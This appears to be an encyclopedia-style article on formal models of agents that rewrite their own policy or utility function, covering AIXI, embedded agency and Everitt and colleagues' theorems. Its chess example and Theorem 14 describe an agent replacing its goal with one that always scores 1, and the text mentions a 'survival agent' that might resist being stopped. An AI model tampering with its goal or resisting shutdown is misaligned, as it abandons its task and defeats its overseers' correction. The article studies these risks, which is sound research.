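# Formal models of agents that can rewrite their own policy or utility function

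## The standard agent model and what it assumes about the agent

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Self-modification occurs when an agent changes the rule by which it will choose its later actions, or the goal by which it will judge them. Computer programs are the obvious candidates, because a program may be able to write to the memory that holds its instructions. Yet reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to collect reward, normally describes the agent as a fixed rule acting on a world from outside. Since the early 2000s, a number of researchers have built formal models that drop this restriction. Most of these models keep large parts of the standard model and change the rest.

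### The loop of actions and percepts

In the standard model, at each time step the agent sends an action to its environment (everything that is not the agent), and the environment returns a percept (whatever the agent observes). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network. Its percepts are readings from cameras and other sensors. Each percept can also include a reward, a number that comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

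*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) bases its theorems on a few definitions. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and it is empty at the start. A policy is a function that takes a history and returns the next action. A belief is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each percept that might follow.

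These definitions assume very little about the world. The next percept may depend on something that happened a million steps ago, and some mistakes may be impossible to undo. They assume much more about the agent, which has no body and no memory apart from the history. Mathematically, the agent is its policy, and Leike mostly uses the two words interchangeably.

A utility function represents the agent's goal by assigning the history a score between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these scores over its whole future. Because the future has no end, this sum can be infinite, which makes it useless for comparing plans. The usual remedy is to give later scores less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The score one step ahead is multiplied by γ, the score two steps ahead by γ², and so on.

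Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the utility of a history equals the last reward received:

$$u(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t) = r_t$$

Other utility functions can depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. A knowledge-seeking agent, for instance, gets high utility from histories it had considered improbable, so it seeks out surprises. Everitt and colleagues prefer utility functions to rewards alone because a goal that refers to actions can help rule out an agent that gets high utility by tampering with the reward signal.

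### The value of an action and of a history

To choose well, the agent needs to know what an action is worth, counting everything that comes after it. The standard model defines two quantities for this, each in terms of the other. Write $h$ for the history so far, $a$ for an action, $e$ for the percept that follows and $\pi$ for the policy. The action value Q and the state value V are then

$$Q^{\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\,u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,\right]$$

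$$V^{\pi}(h) = Q^{\pi}(h\,\pi(h))$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_e$ stands for the average over possible percepts, weighted by the agent's belief. The value of an action is its immediate score plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, and the value of a situation is the value of the action the policy picks in it. The value of a situation is usually called the "state value", although in this general setting the "state" is the entire history. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value after any history.

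Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9. Its value is

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10$$

The recursive definition gives the same value, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With rewards capped at 1, no policy can do better than this, and rewards after the twentieth step contribute only about 1.2 of the 10. Leike divides values by the total discount weight, which would make the same policy worth 1 instead of 10 but keep the ranking of policies the same.

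The superscripts assume that the agent's policy never changes. The same $\pi$ appears on both sides of the first equation, so if one expands the recursion for a thousand steps, $\pi$ chooses all thousand actions. This is correct for an agent that cannot change, but an agent that can change may be following a different policy by the later steps, and the formula would still evaluate those steps as if $\pi$ were choosing the actions.

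### AIXI

The best-known idealised agent in this framework is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, puts forward as a mathematical definition of the problem of artificial intelligence. AIXI starts out ignorant of which world it is in. It considers every computer program that might be producing its percepts and weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. Programs that contradict the history drop out, and this elimination is how AIXI learns, as Hutter's later survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step $m$, on the supposition that it will also choose the best action at every step in between:

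$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, $q$ is a candidate program for the environment and $\ell(q)$ is its length. No real computer can compute this exactly. Hutter also describes a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which he ranks above every other agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and runs for at most $t$ units of time per step. AIXI*tl* itself takes time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, and $2^l$ is about 10³⁰ for programs of 100 bits.

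### An agent outside its world

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two computing machines joined by two tapes, one on which the agent writes actions and one on which the environment writes percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. This makes precise the standard model's assumption that the agent's actions can affect the agent itself only through the percepts that come back. A percept can change the agent's next action, since the policy takes the history as input, but nothing in the environment can change the policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call such an agent a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, and compare it to a person playing a video game.

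Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate that comparison with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so she can change herself, and other things can change her too. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but Demski and Garrabrant complain that nobody has an equally good theory of Emmy.

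The private work tape also lets the agent compute for any length of time without penalty. Hutter assumes unlimited computation and counts only how many rounds of interaction an agent needs. In his example, AIXI receives a public key and a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Breaking the cipher means finding the prime factors of a very large number, which is extremely slow by any method he considers practical. But a short program can describe the procedure, so AIXI needs very little information to learn it, and decryption therefore counts as easy. Doing the same work faster, one of the main reasons a real program might rewrite itself, has no value in the standard model. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, has to include computation time in the utility function for a speed-up to count as an improvement.

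A subtler problem is that AIXI cannot represent itself in its model of the world, because its hypotheses are all programs and no program can compute AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses do not include the true environment. The usual learning guarantees assume that the true environment is included, so they do not apply in this case.

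Leike considers the dualistic picture accurate for an algorithm that plays chess, Go or a video game, which helps to explain why it is so common. It is much less convincing for a machine with a body or with write access to its own files. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal and patches its own code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The change is deliberate in the first case and accidental in the second, but in both a different function from histories to actions determines the machine's behaviour afterwards. The standard model can represent the movement of the robot's arm and the picture from the rover's camera, but not the change of function.

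Hutter's own example is a robot that can work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, too late to learn that it should have recharged. The standard model can handle this case, though imperfectly, by treating death as an endless run of zero rewards. It can also handle irreversible mistakes in general. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to a reward of 0 forever. The right action in one world is wrong in the other, so no agent can be sure of doing well in both. But in all these cases the policy itself survives intact. Formally, the dead robot is still a valid decision rule whose actions no longer have any effect. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) lists more of what the separation between agent and environment hides: real agents depend on their environment for resources, and the environment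 can spy on them, manipulate them and damage them.

### Why ordinary learning does not count

Everitt and colleagues say that Q-learning, a standard machine learning algorithm, makes no self-modifications, even though its behaviour changes as it learns. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, where a state is a summary of the present situation. It revises the table after every reward and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, so its map from states to actions changes over time.

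Suppose a program presses one of two buttons each round. It keeps one estimate per button, presses the button with the higher estimate, and then moves that estimate halfway towards the reward it got. The estimates start at 0.6 for the left button and 0.5 for the right. The program presses left and gets nothing, so the left estimate falls to 0.3 and it presses right next. Although its preferred button has changed, the program is still following the same function from histories to actions. Anyone could have worked out that function from the code before the first press: the program presses left when the history is empty, right after a left press that gave a reward of 0, left again after a left press that gave a reward of 1, and so on. The estimates only summarize the history. If the program also explores at random, the function gives probabilities instead of definite actions, but it is still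 fixed.

The program could also have an instruction that overwrites its updating rule with "always press left". If it uses that instruction during the first round, it will press left again even if its first left press brought no reward. The presses and rewards up to that point are the same as before, but the next action is different because the program has replaced the rule that selects it, which is a form of self-modification. Schmidhuber, who wants agents to be able to modify their own learning procedures, says that in traditional learning algorithms the procedure that improves the policy is hardwired and is not part of the policy it improves.

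The boundary depends partly on how we describe the agent. We can treat the original program and everything it might turn itself into as one large policy. This description works as long as the hardware is reliable and the program does nothing at random, because the original code and the percepts then determine everything that follows. But it no longer treats the successor, meaning the policy, utility function or program that takes over at the next step, as something the agent could choose well or badly. It therefore also leaves out whether the agent foresaw what that successor would do. The description fails for the rover, because a rock partly caused its new policy.

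### Three ways to drop the assumption

The smallest change to the standard model that allows self-modification is to give each action a second component, which names the policy or utility function that will be in force at the next step. The rest of the loop stays the same. Everitt and colleagues take this approach, which makes self-modification explicit enough to prove theorems about but assumes that the agent can adopt any policy or utility function that has a name, instantly and without error.

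Models of embedded code put the agent's program inside the environment, where other processes can read or change it. In the most extreme version, due to Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the environment also runs the program, and the agent is only a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions, but the idea remains in use. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines the environment as a universal computation that also simulates the agent.

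In a gated rewrite, an agent may change its own code only after the change passes a check. The check addresses the concern that most changes to a working program make it worse. In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the check is a formal proof that the rewrite will raise expected utility. Other designs require only a test or statistical evidence.

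## Actions that name the next policy or utility function

Everitt and colleagues define two models in which an action also chooses the agent's successor. In the policy model, the action at time $t$ is a pair:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\ p_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check{a}_t$, is the world action, such as a chess move or the turn of a wheel. The second part, $p_{t+1}$, is a name from a set $\mathcal{P}$. An interpretation function $\iota$ maps each name to a policy. The policy $\pi_{t+1}=\iota(p_{t+1})$ chooses the next action, which also includes a name for the policy that follows it. The name has the subscript $t+1$ because the agent selects it at time $t$ for the policy that will act at time $t+1$. The names could be computer programs, with $\iota$ as their interpreter.

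The initial policy $\pi_1$ is guaranteed to choose only the first action. It stays in use only if its action at each step names it as the next policy, because the model has no default that keeps the current policy. World actions and percepts come from finite sets, and the rest of the standard loop is unchanged.

### A machine that works or idles

Suppose a machine has two world actions, work and idle, and two policy names, W and I. The policy named W always works and names W again, while the policy named I always idles and names I again. Each action pairs a world action with a name, so there are four possible actions: (work, W), (work, I), (idle, W) and (idle, I).

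Suppose the owner pays 1 for working on odd-numbered days, 1 for idling on even-numbered days, and nothing otherwise. The machine's only percept is the day's payment. An initial policy that works on day one and then hands over to I produces this history:

$$\underbrace{\text{work, I},\ 1}_{\text{day 1}}\quad \underbrace{\text{idle, I},\ 1}_{\text{day 2}}\quad \underbrace{\text{idle, I},\ 0}_{\text{day 3}}\quad \underbrace{\text{idle, I},\ 1}_{\text{day 4}}\quad\ldots$$

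The initial policy chooses only the first day's action. Policies W and I never switch to each other, so that action determines the machine's whole future. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four possible first actions have the following values.

| First action | What the machine does | Discounted pay |
|---|---|---|
| (work, W) | works every day | 5.26 |
| (work, I) | works once, then always idles | 5.74 |
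| (idle, W) | idles once, then always works | 4.26 |
| (idle, I) | idles every day | 4.74 |

Everitt and colleagues call a policy non-modifying if it always names itself as the next policy. W and I are non-modifying, but the policy that works once and then names I is not. A non-modifying policy can still learn and react to what it observes.

If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only one name, every action has the same second part, so we can drop it. This leaves the standard agent, which cannot change its initial policy.

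Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, adopt this model and state the one change it requires in the rules of probability. In the standard model, a history is possible only if every action in it agrees with the initial policy. Here the action at time $t$ must agree with $\pi_t$, the policy named one step earlier. Much of an agent's behaviour depends on whether it makes the same correction when it forecasts its own future.

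### Why policies need names

Everitt and colleagues show that an action cannot contain the next policy itself, instead of a name for it, if every policy is to be available. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies and $|\Pi|$ its size. A history records past actions, so if actions contained policies, histories would too. There would be at least one history of length one for each policy, and therefore at least as many histories as policies. But a policy can pick any action after each history, independently of what it picks after the others, so even with only two actions there would be at least $2^{|\Pi|}$ policies. Cantor proved that $2^{|S|}$ is larger than $|S|$ for every set $S$, including infinite sets, so the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible.

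A small example shows how quickly the number of policies grows. With three policies, one world action and one percept, there are three actions and three histories of length one. A policy must choose one of the three actions after each history, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to choose, and the original three policies were not all of them. If actions can name all 27, the same count gives 27²⁷, or about 4 × 10³⁸.

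We can also describe a policy that has no name. In the work-or-idle machine, let D be a policy that on day two does the opposite of what the policy named on day one would then do. D idles if the first action named W and works if it named I, so it differs from both W and I, and neither name refers to it. Adding a name for D does not help, because the same construction gives a policy missing from the new list, and from any other list, however long. If the names are all possible programs, no program can compute the resulting D, because that program would be a name for it.

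This is not much of a loss for a real computer, which can only run programs anyway, but the best policy might be one without a name.

### A name for the best policy

The work-or-idle machine is in this situation. Its best policy is to work on odd days and idle on even ones, which earns 1 every day and is worth 10. Neither policy W nor policy I does this. An initial policy could start the alternation, but it would have to hand over to W or I after one day, so its value would be at most 5.74. We can fix this by adding a third name, A, for a policy that takes whichever action earns 1 that day and then names A again.

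In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues prove that this remedy is always available. Two things make this difficult to prove. First, infinitely many names give infinitely many actions, and an infinite set of options need not contain a best one. For example, if option $n$ is worth $1-1/n$, each option is worse than the next. Second, adding a name changes the set of actions, and therefore the sets of histories and policies, so a policy that was best before the addition might not be best after it.

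The proof avoids both difficulties by ignoring the names at first. Any policy, together with its chain of successors, produces a pattern of world actions in response to percepts. This pattern is itself an ordinary policy in the standard model, and Everitt and colleagues call it the associated world policy. If neither the agent's belief nor its utility function depends on the names, the original policy and its associated world policy have the same value.

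World actions are finite in number, and for that case a best policy is known to exist. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved this for finite sets of actions and observations and rewards between 0 and 1, provided that the expected value still to come shrinks to nothing as time goes on. A constant discount factor below 1 guarantees that. Now take the best world policy, invent a new name $p^*$, and let $p^*$ stand for the policy that always takes the best world action and always names $p^*$. No policy in the enlarged model can do better, because each of them is worth only as much as some world policy. (The proof passes over what the old policies should do after histories that contain the new name. Any choice will do, for the same reason.)

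The proof implies that some agent that never rewrites itself can achieve anything that a self-rewriting agent can. A rewrite can improve an agent that started with a poor policy or harm one that started with a good policy, but it cannot make an agent do better than the best fixed policy. The model is therefore much better suited to studying whether self-modification is dangerous than to studying why anyone would want it.

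### Naming a goal instead of a policy

In the utility model, the second part of the action is a utility function: $a_t = (\check{a}_t, u_{t+1})$. At the next step, the agent follows a policy that is optimal for $u_{t+1}$. To keep its goal, the agent names its current utility function again. If there is only one utility function to choose from, the model reduces to the standard agent model.

An action can contain the next utility function itself instead of a name for it. Utility functions score sequences of world actions and percepts, which don't include earlier choices of utility function. This avoids the circularity that would make the set of policies larger than itself.

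The paper's example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function $u_1$ is the last reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good chess moves, but the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers that it can submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

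In the model's notation, an ordinary move is (Knight F3, $u_1$), and the hack is an action whose second part is the constant function 1. After the hack, every possible future gets the top score, so all moves, including illegal ones, are tied for best and the agent has no reason to try to win. Whether the agent would choose the hack depends on whether it judges the future by its old utility function or the new one.

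Two related cases fall outside the model. In the first, the agent tampers with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. This leaves $u_1$ in place but corrupts the percepts that $u_1$ takes as input, so Everitt and colleagues class it as wireheading, not self-modification. In the second, someone else restores the old utility function. Everitt and colleagues remark that the hacked agent would only need to prevent this, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their model cannot represent it, because only the agent's own actions can change the agent.

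### How far the two models coincide

A change of goal changes behaviour, so one can treat a utility function as a name. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of utility functions and let $\iota(u)$ be an optimal policy for $u$. This makes the utility model look like the narrower of the two, since its successors must all be optimal for something. Everitt and colleagues show that this is hardly a restriction. For any policy $\pi$ of the standard model, define

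$$u^{\pi}(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ would have chosen } a_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under $u^\pi$, following $\pi$ scores 1 at every step, the most any utility function can give. Each departure from $\pi$ loses that step's score, and nothing later makes up for it, so $\pi$ is optimal for $u^\pi$. If $\pi$ is the policy that always idles, for example, the goal $u^\pi$ is satisfied exactly when the machine idles. Naming a suitable new goal can therefore produce any change of behaviour that naming a new policy can.

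Everitt and colleagues claim this "at least" for the standard case without self-modification, and the caution seems right. The function $u^\pi$ depends only on world actions, so it does not directly determine which utility functions the successor will name. The two models also differ for an agent that uses its future utility functions to evaluate its future. Such an agent can raise its score by choosing a utility function that is easier to satisfy, which it cannot do in the policy model.

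The construction also shows that having a utility function requires very little in this theory. For example, a chess program that resigns every game because of a fault is optimal for the goal of resigning. The utility model can represent such damage only as a new goal that the program pursues perfectly.

Nor does every goal that shifts over time involve a rewrite. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent with a pool of candidate utility functions, whose probabilities change as evidence comes in. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard notes that the average over the pool, weighted by those probabilities, is itself a single utility function of the history:

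$$u'(h) = \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\,u(h)$$

Dewey's agent has had the goal $u'$ all along. Only its evidence changes, as when the learning program's button estimates changed while its policy stayed the same.

### Hibbard's self-modifying policy functions

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already used a similar model. His question was whether an agent designed not to deceive itself might rewrite its utility function into one that would. He defines a self-modifying policy function as a function that takes a history $h$ and returns two things, an action $a'$ and the policy function $\pi'$ to use next. Its value is

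$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad \text{where } \langle a',\pi'\rangle = \pi(h)$$

The value $v(\pi', ha')$ of the history with the action added is an average over the observations that might follow. This value depends on the successor $\pi'$, so the agent takes into account which policy it will follow next. It picks the action and successor with the highest value.

Hibbard does not use a separate set of names for policy functions. He leaves open how to define their set, "by a set of programs or in some other way", as long as it contains the optimal one. His histories contain only actions and observations, with no record of past successors, so the contradiction about sizes does not arise. A policy function that keeps itself still has itself as an output, which ordinary set theory does not allow. Defining the functions as programs avoids this smaller problem, since a program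 can output a copy of its own text.

A successor can be any policy that a different utility function or discount factor would produce, so the agent can change its goal or its patience, but it scores every option with its present $u$ and $\gamma$. Hibbard concludes that the agent will change neither, assuming that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program and that the agent switches only for a strict improvement. He defends the second assumption by asking why an agent should go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain. That is a fair question, but his value function does not include effort, so the tie-breaking rule stands in for it.

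The models of Hibbard and of Everitt and colleagues also assume a constant discount factor $\gamma$, which Hibbard needs to keep his equations simple. This assumption leaves out one of the more sensible reasons for an agent to rewrite itself, which is to stop itself from abandoning its plans later. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At each step it plans to collect at the next, but when the next step arrives it makes the same plan again, so it never collects anything. Judged by its current preferences, the agent would do well to install a successor that is certain to collect at the next step. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that foresees such a lapse may gain by giving up something to bind itself in advance. The economist Robert Strotz showed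 that, among discount rules that depend only on how far off a reward is, a constant factor is the only one that never produces these reversals.

### A successor chosen within limits of time and memory

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) require the agent to produce an action and its next policy at each step within $\tilde{t}$ steps of computation, using at most $\tilde{l}$ bits of memory for both its code and its working space. If the agent does not finish in time, default values replace its output.

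Orseau and Ring's policy also receives only the latest observation, whereas a policy in the model of Everitt and colleagues receives the whole history at every step. To remember anything, Orseau and Ring's policy must write it into its successor, which might be the same code with the new observation "written somewhere in it". All learning from past observations is therefore a rewrite. Q-learning, which is one fixed policy for Everitt and colleagues, would have to replace itself in Orseau and Ring's model every time it updated its table.

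The limits remove some of the earlier difficulties. There are finitely many codes of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits (2,047 for 10 bits, counting shorter ones), so each successor can be named by its own code and a best one must exist. The limits also give speed some value. Deciding on a successor uses time that the agent could have spent deciding on an action, and a faster program may finish a calculation that a slower one would have to abandon. But the utility function depends only on actions and observations, so an agent that answers with half its time left scores no higher than one that gives the same answer at the last moment.

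Orseau and Ring define the optimal agent as the initial program with the highest expected utility among all those that fit the resource limits. That program is computable and runs within the limits, but the search that selects it is unbounded, and they note that the definition is uncomputable. They therefore specify what a good resource-bounded self-modifier would be without explaining how a program under those limits could tell a good successor from a bad one.

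### Beliefs and goals that ignore rewrites

All three models share an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence. A function is modification-independent if it gives the same result for any two histories with the same world actions and percepts, even if their actions name different policies or utility functions. Everitt and colleagues require this of the agent's belief and of every utility function. Orseau and Ring build it in by letting the environment respond to actions and observations but not to the sequence of policies, and Hibbard's histories don't contain the policies at all.

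Under this assumption, the work-or-idle machine must expect the same pay on day one from (work, W) as from (work, I). The two actions also count equally towards its goal that day. They differ only in what the machine does from day two on.

For utility functions, the assumption is deliberate. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers don't need to penalise all rewrites in the utility function to prevent dangerous ones, because an agent that judges its future in the right way will avoid harmful rewrites anyway. They add that some rewrites are useful, such as one that makes the agent faster and leaves its behaviour essentially the same, and that it might be hard to write a utility function that permits only those.

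They give less justification for the assumption about beliefs, which they call "mainly a technical" one. They consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity, so that the next percept cannot depend on what the agent did to itself. That may hold for a sealed machine, but not for one whose owner inspects the code every evening and cuts the pay if I is installed, even if the machine worked all day. It also fails for a machine whose partner will sign a contract only after reading its new code.

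The paper's chess example fits the assumption imperfectly. The command that replaces the utility function goes through the same interface as the moves, and it is not a legal move, so the reward for that turn would presumably drop. One can make the example fit by treating the world action as "submit an illegal string". But in the model every world action can be combined with every utility function, so the agent could also play Knight F3 and replace its utility function in the same turn, without losing reward.

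Tětek and colleagues list modification-independence and unlimited self-modification among the technical choices in their setup. They suspect that many realistic alternatives would lead to similar conclusions over long periods, but say this intuition still needs checking. The existence proof, however, requires modification-independence. If percepts or scores depended on the names, a policy and its associated world policy could have different values, and that step of the argument would fail.

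### What the models leave out

Neither of Everitt and colleagues' models includes rewrites of the agent's beliefs. The agent predicts percepts in the same way whatever successor it names. Hibbard gives a reason for treating beliefs separately. An agent can judge a new goal by using its current prediction method to work out what would follow. It cannot judge a new prediction method this way, because it would be relying on the old method to judge its replacement. The new method has to be tested on past observations instead. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he therefore makes updating predictions a fixed part of the agent's design, not something the agent chooses in order to gain utility.

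Models with named successors leave out cases in which an agent changes how it learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) covers some of them, including an agent that changes its hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules it picks from. Its main theorem is about guarantees that a learner with enough data will probably have a small error, whatever process generated the data. These guarantees survive self-modification if and only if all the hypothesis classes the agent could ever reach, taken together, have bounded capacity (roughly, a limit on the variety of patterns they can fit). An agent that keeps moving to richer classes can lose the guarantee, even if each one looks sensible at the time.

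A rewrite in those models also takes no time. One could add a world action called "install" that costs a day's pay, but the agent wouldn't have to use it, since it can name any successor while working. As in the standard model, speed has no value, because a slow program and a fast program that always give the same answers are two names for one policy. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless mention speed as a reason not to punish rewrites.

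A named rewrite never fails, and the agent knows what each name stands for. If the names are programs, this is a great deal to know, because no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do. In a later technical report, which they have since replaced with another, Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, drop the names. There the next policy is

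$$\pi_{t+1} = C_{s_t a_t}(\pi_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the action and $C$ is what they call a policy corruption function. The same action can leave the agent intact in one state of the world and damaged in another, and since the agent does not observe the state directly, it may not know which to expect. The model with names is the special case in which the action alone determines the new policy.

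Finally, a rewrite affects the agent's observations only through its successors' behaviour. Nobody but the agent can make a rewrite, so its owner cannot correct its goal, and its design cannot include the scheduled goal updates that Hibbard wants for an agent that keeps relearning what people value.

Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate an agent's ability to modify itself to show that an agent that can make any rewrite at any moment can still decline to make a harmful one. A less capable agent has fewer opportunities to rewrite itself, so they expect the result to hold for it too. Tětek and colleagues defend the same assumption as a worst case, and add that an agent with limited means might come close to unlimited self-modification over a long enough period.

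The inference from more capable agents to less capable ones holds as long as an agent that loses names still has one for its own policy. If the work-or-idle machine loses A, the name of the alternating policy, it must switch to a worse policy, however well it plans. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does assume that the initial policy has a name.

A second gap, which is harder to close, is that a proof about the unlimited agent does not cover the risks to an agent that sometimes gets a different successor from the one it named. Tětek and colleagues describe the unlimited agent as the worst case in comparison with one whose powers are limited "but still perfectly controlled". An agent without perfect control does not have a subset of the unlimited agent's options, and it faces risks that the unlimited agent never does.

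## How the agent's forecast of its own rewrites decides what it does

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that can name any successor may name a good one or a bad one, depending on which policy it expects to choose its later actions and which utility function it uses to judge the results.

### Two forecasts of the same future

A belief gives probabilities for percepts only, so to forecast a whole history the agent must also predict its own actions. The *realistic measure*, $\rho_{\text{re}}$, gives probabilities for histories on the assumption that the action at time $t$ comes from $\pi_t$, the policy named one step earlier. The *ignorant measure*, $\rho_{\text{ig}}$, assumes that every action comes from the initial policy $\pi_1$, whatever the earlier actions named:

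$$\rho_{\text{re}}(a_t \mid h) = 1 \text{ if } a_t = \pi_t(h), \qquad \rho_{\text{ig}}(a_t \mid h) = 1 \text{ if } a_t = \pi_1(h)$$

All other actions have probability 0. The percepts have the same probabilities under both measures.

Suppose the initial policy of the work-or-idle machine works every day but, on day one, names the idling policy I as its replacement. Under the realistic measure, the machine works once and then idles forever, because I takes over on day two. Under the ignorant measure, it works forever, even though the same forecast includes the machine installing I on day one.

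### Three ways to score a plan

Everitt and colleagues define three value functions. Let $u_t$ be the utility function the agent has while it is planning, and let $u_a$ and $\pi_a$ be the utility function and policy that an action $a$ puts in charge of the next step. The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic values of the action are then

$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\,u_a(hae) + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(hae)\,\right]$$

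$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\,u_t(hae) + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(hae)\,\right]$$

$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\,u_t(hae) + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_a}(hae)\,\right]$$

As in the standard model, the value $V$ of a history is the value of the action that the policy picks there.

The ignorant formula is the standard one, applied to an agent that can change itself. It uses the current utility function to evaluate every future step and the current policy to choose every future action. The realistic formula also evaluates with the current utility function, but it uses the newly named policy to choose the next action. The hedonistic formula evaluates each step with the utility function that the agent has just installed. In the policy model the utility function never changes, so the hedonistic and ignorant values are the same.

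This example replaces the machine's alternating rewards with a simpler goal that assigns 0.6 to each day it works and 0 to each day it idles. The discount factor is 0.9, so working forever is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The ignorant scores below assume the machine plans to work every day from day two.

| First action | Realistic score | Ignorant score |
|---|---|---|
| (work, W) | 6 | 6 |
| (work, I) | 0.6 | 6 |
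| (idle, W) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| (idle, I) | 0 | 5.4 |

The realistic agent predicts that it would lose 5.4 by installing I after a day's work. The ignorant agent values the two successors equally, although it still prefers working today to idling.

If the machine is a hedonistic agent, it chooses a goal instead of a policy. Keeping its present goal forever scores 6. Switching at once to a utility function that always returns 1 scores 10, whether the machine works or idles. Waiting a day before switching scores 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, so the best plan is to switch immediately.

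Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its expected total discounted utility under its original utility function and the realistic measure. A hedonistic agent that switches goals and idles from the first day therefore has a performance of 0, although it scored its own plan at 10.

### Why a hedonistic agent changes its goal

Theorem 14 generalises the last calculation. Suppose the agent can adopt the utility function that assigns 1 to every history. Any policy that always chooses this function then has the highest possible hedonistic value after every history, whatever world actions it takes. This is because no utility function gives more than 1 per step, so no policy can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this policy reaches that limit.

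Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts its successors correctly, so better foresight would not help. A machine that knew it would idle for the rest of its existence would still score the switch at 10, because its new goal rewards idling as much as working.

They worry most about a "survival agent", which cares only about staying in operation to keep receiving maximal scores and might be hard to stop. In a milder outcome they mention, the agent does not care whether anyone shuts it down. They do not settle when each would occur. The theorem fits the milder outcome better, because its utility function gives 1 to every history, including those in which the machine has stopped doing anything. The agent would have a motive to survive only under some further assumption, for example that scores stop arriving when the power goes off.

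### Why an ignorant agent has no preference

Theorem 15 assumes that the belief, the utility function and all the policies involved do not depend on past rewrites. Under this assumption, two policies that differ only in the successor they select after one particular history have the same ignorant value.

The two actions have the same world part, so the agent expects the same percepts and the same utility at that step. It also forecasts that its old plan will continue regardless of the name it has just chosen, so the expected utilities at all later steps are equal too. An optimal ignorant policy may therefore rewrite itself at any moment or never, and its successor may be terrible.

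Agents built on the dualist picture, in which actions cannot affect the agent, are typically ignorant in this sense. The term describes how an agent scores its plans, not what it knows. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could model self-modification accurately and still rank its plans by the ignorant formula.

### Why a realistic agent's successors behave well

Theorem 16 is the main result. It assumes that the belief and the original utility function $u_1$ are modification-independent, that the initial policy $\pi_1$ has a name, and that $\pi_1$ is optimal for the realistic value function. Then at every time $t$, whatever percepts have arrived,

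$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

where $h$ is the history that the agent's successive policies have produced. In other words, the policy now in charge picks an action that is exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have picked.

The proof first shows that past rewrites don't affect the value of acting optimally. The optimal policy from the existence proof never rewrites itself and ignores earlier names, so its value depends only on world actions and percepts. All optimal policies have the same value, so this is true of all of them.

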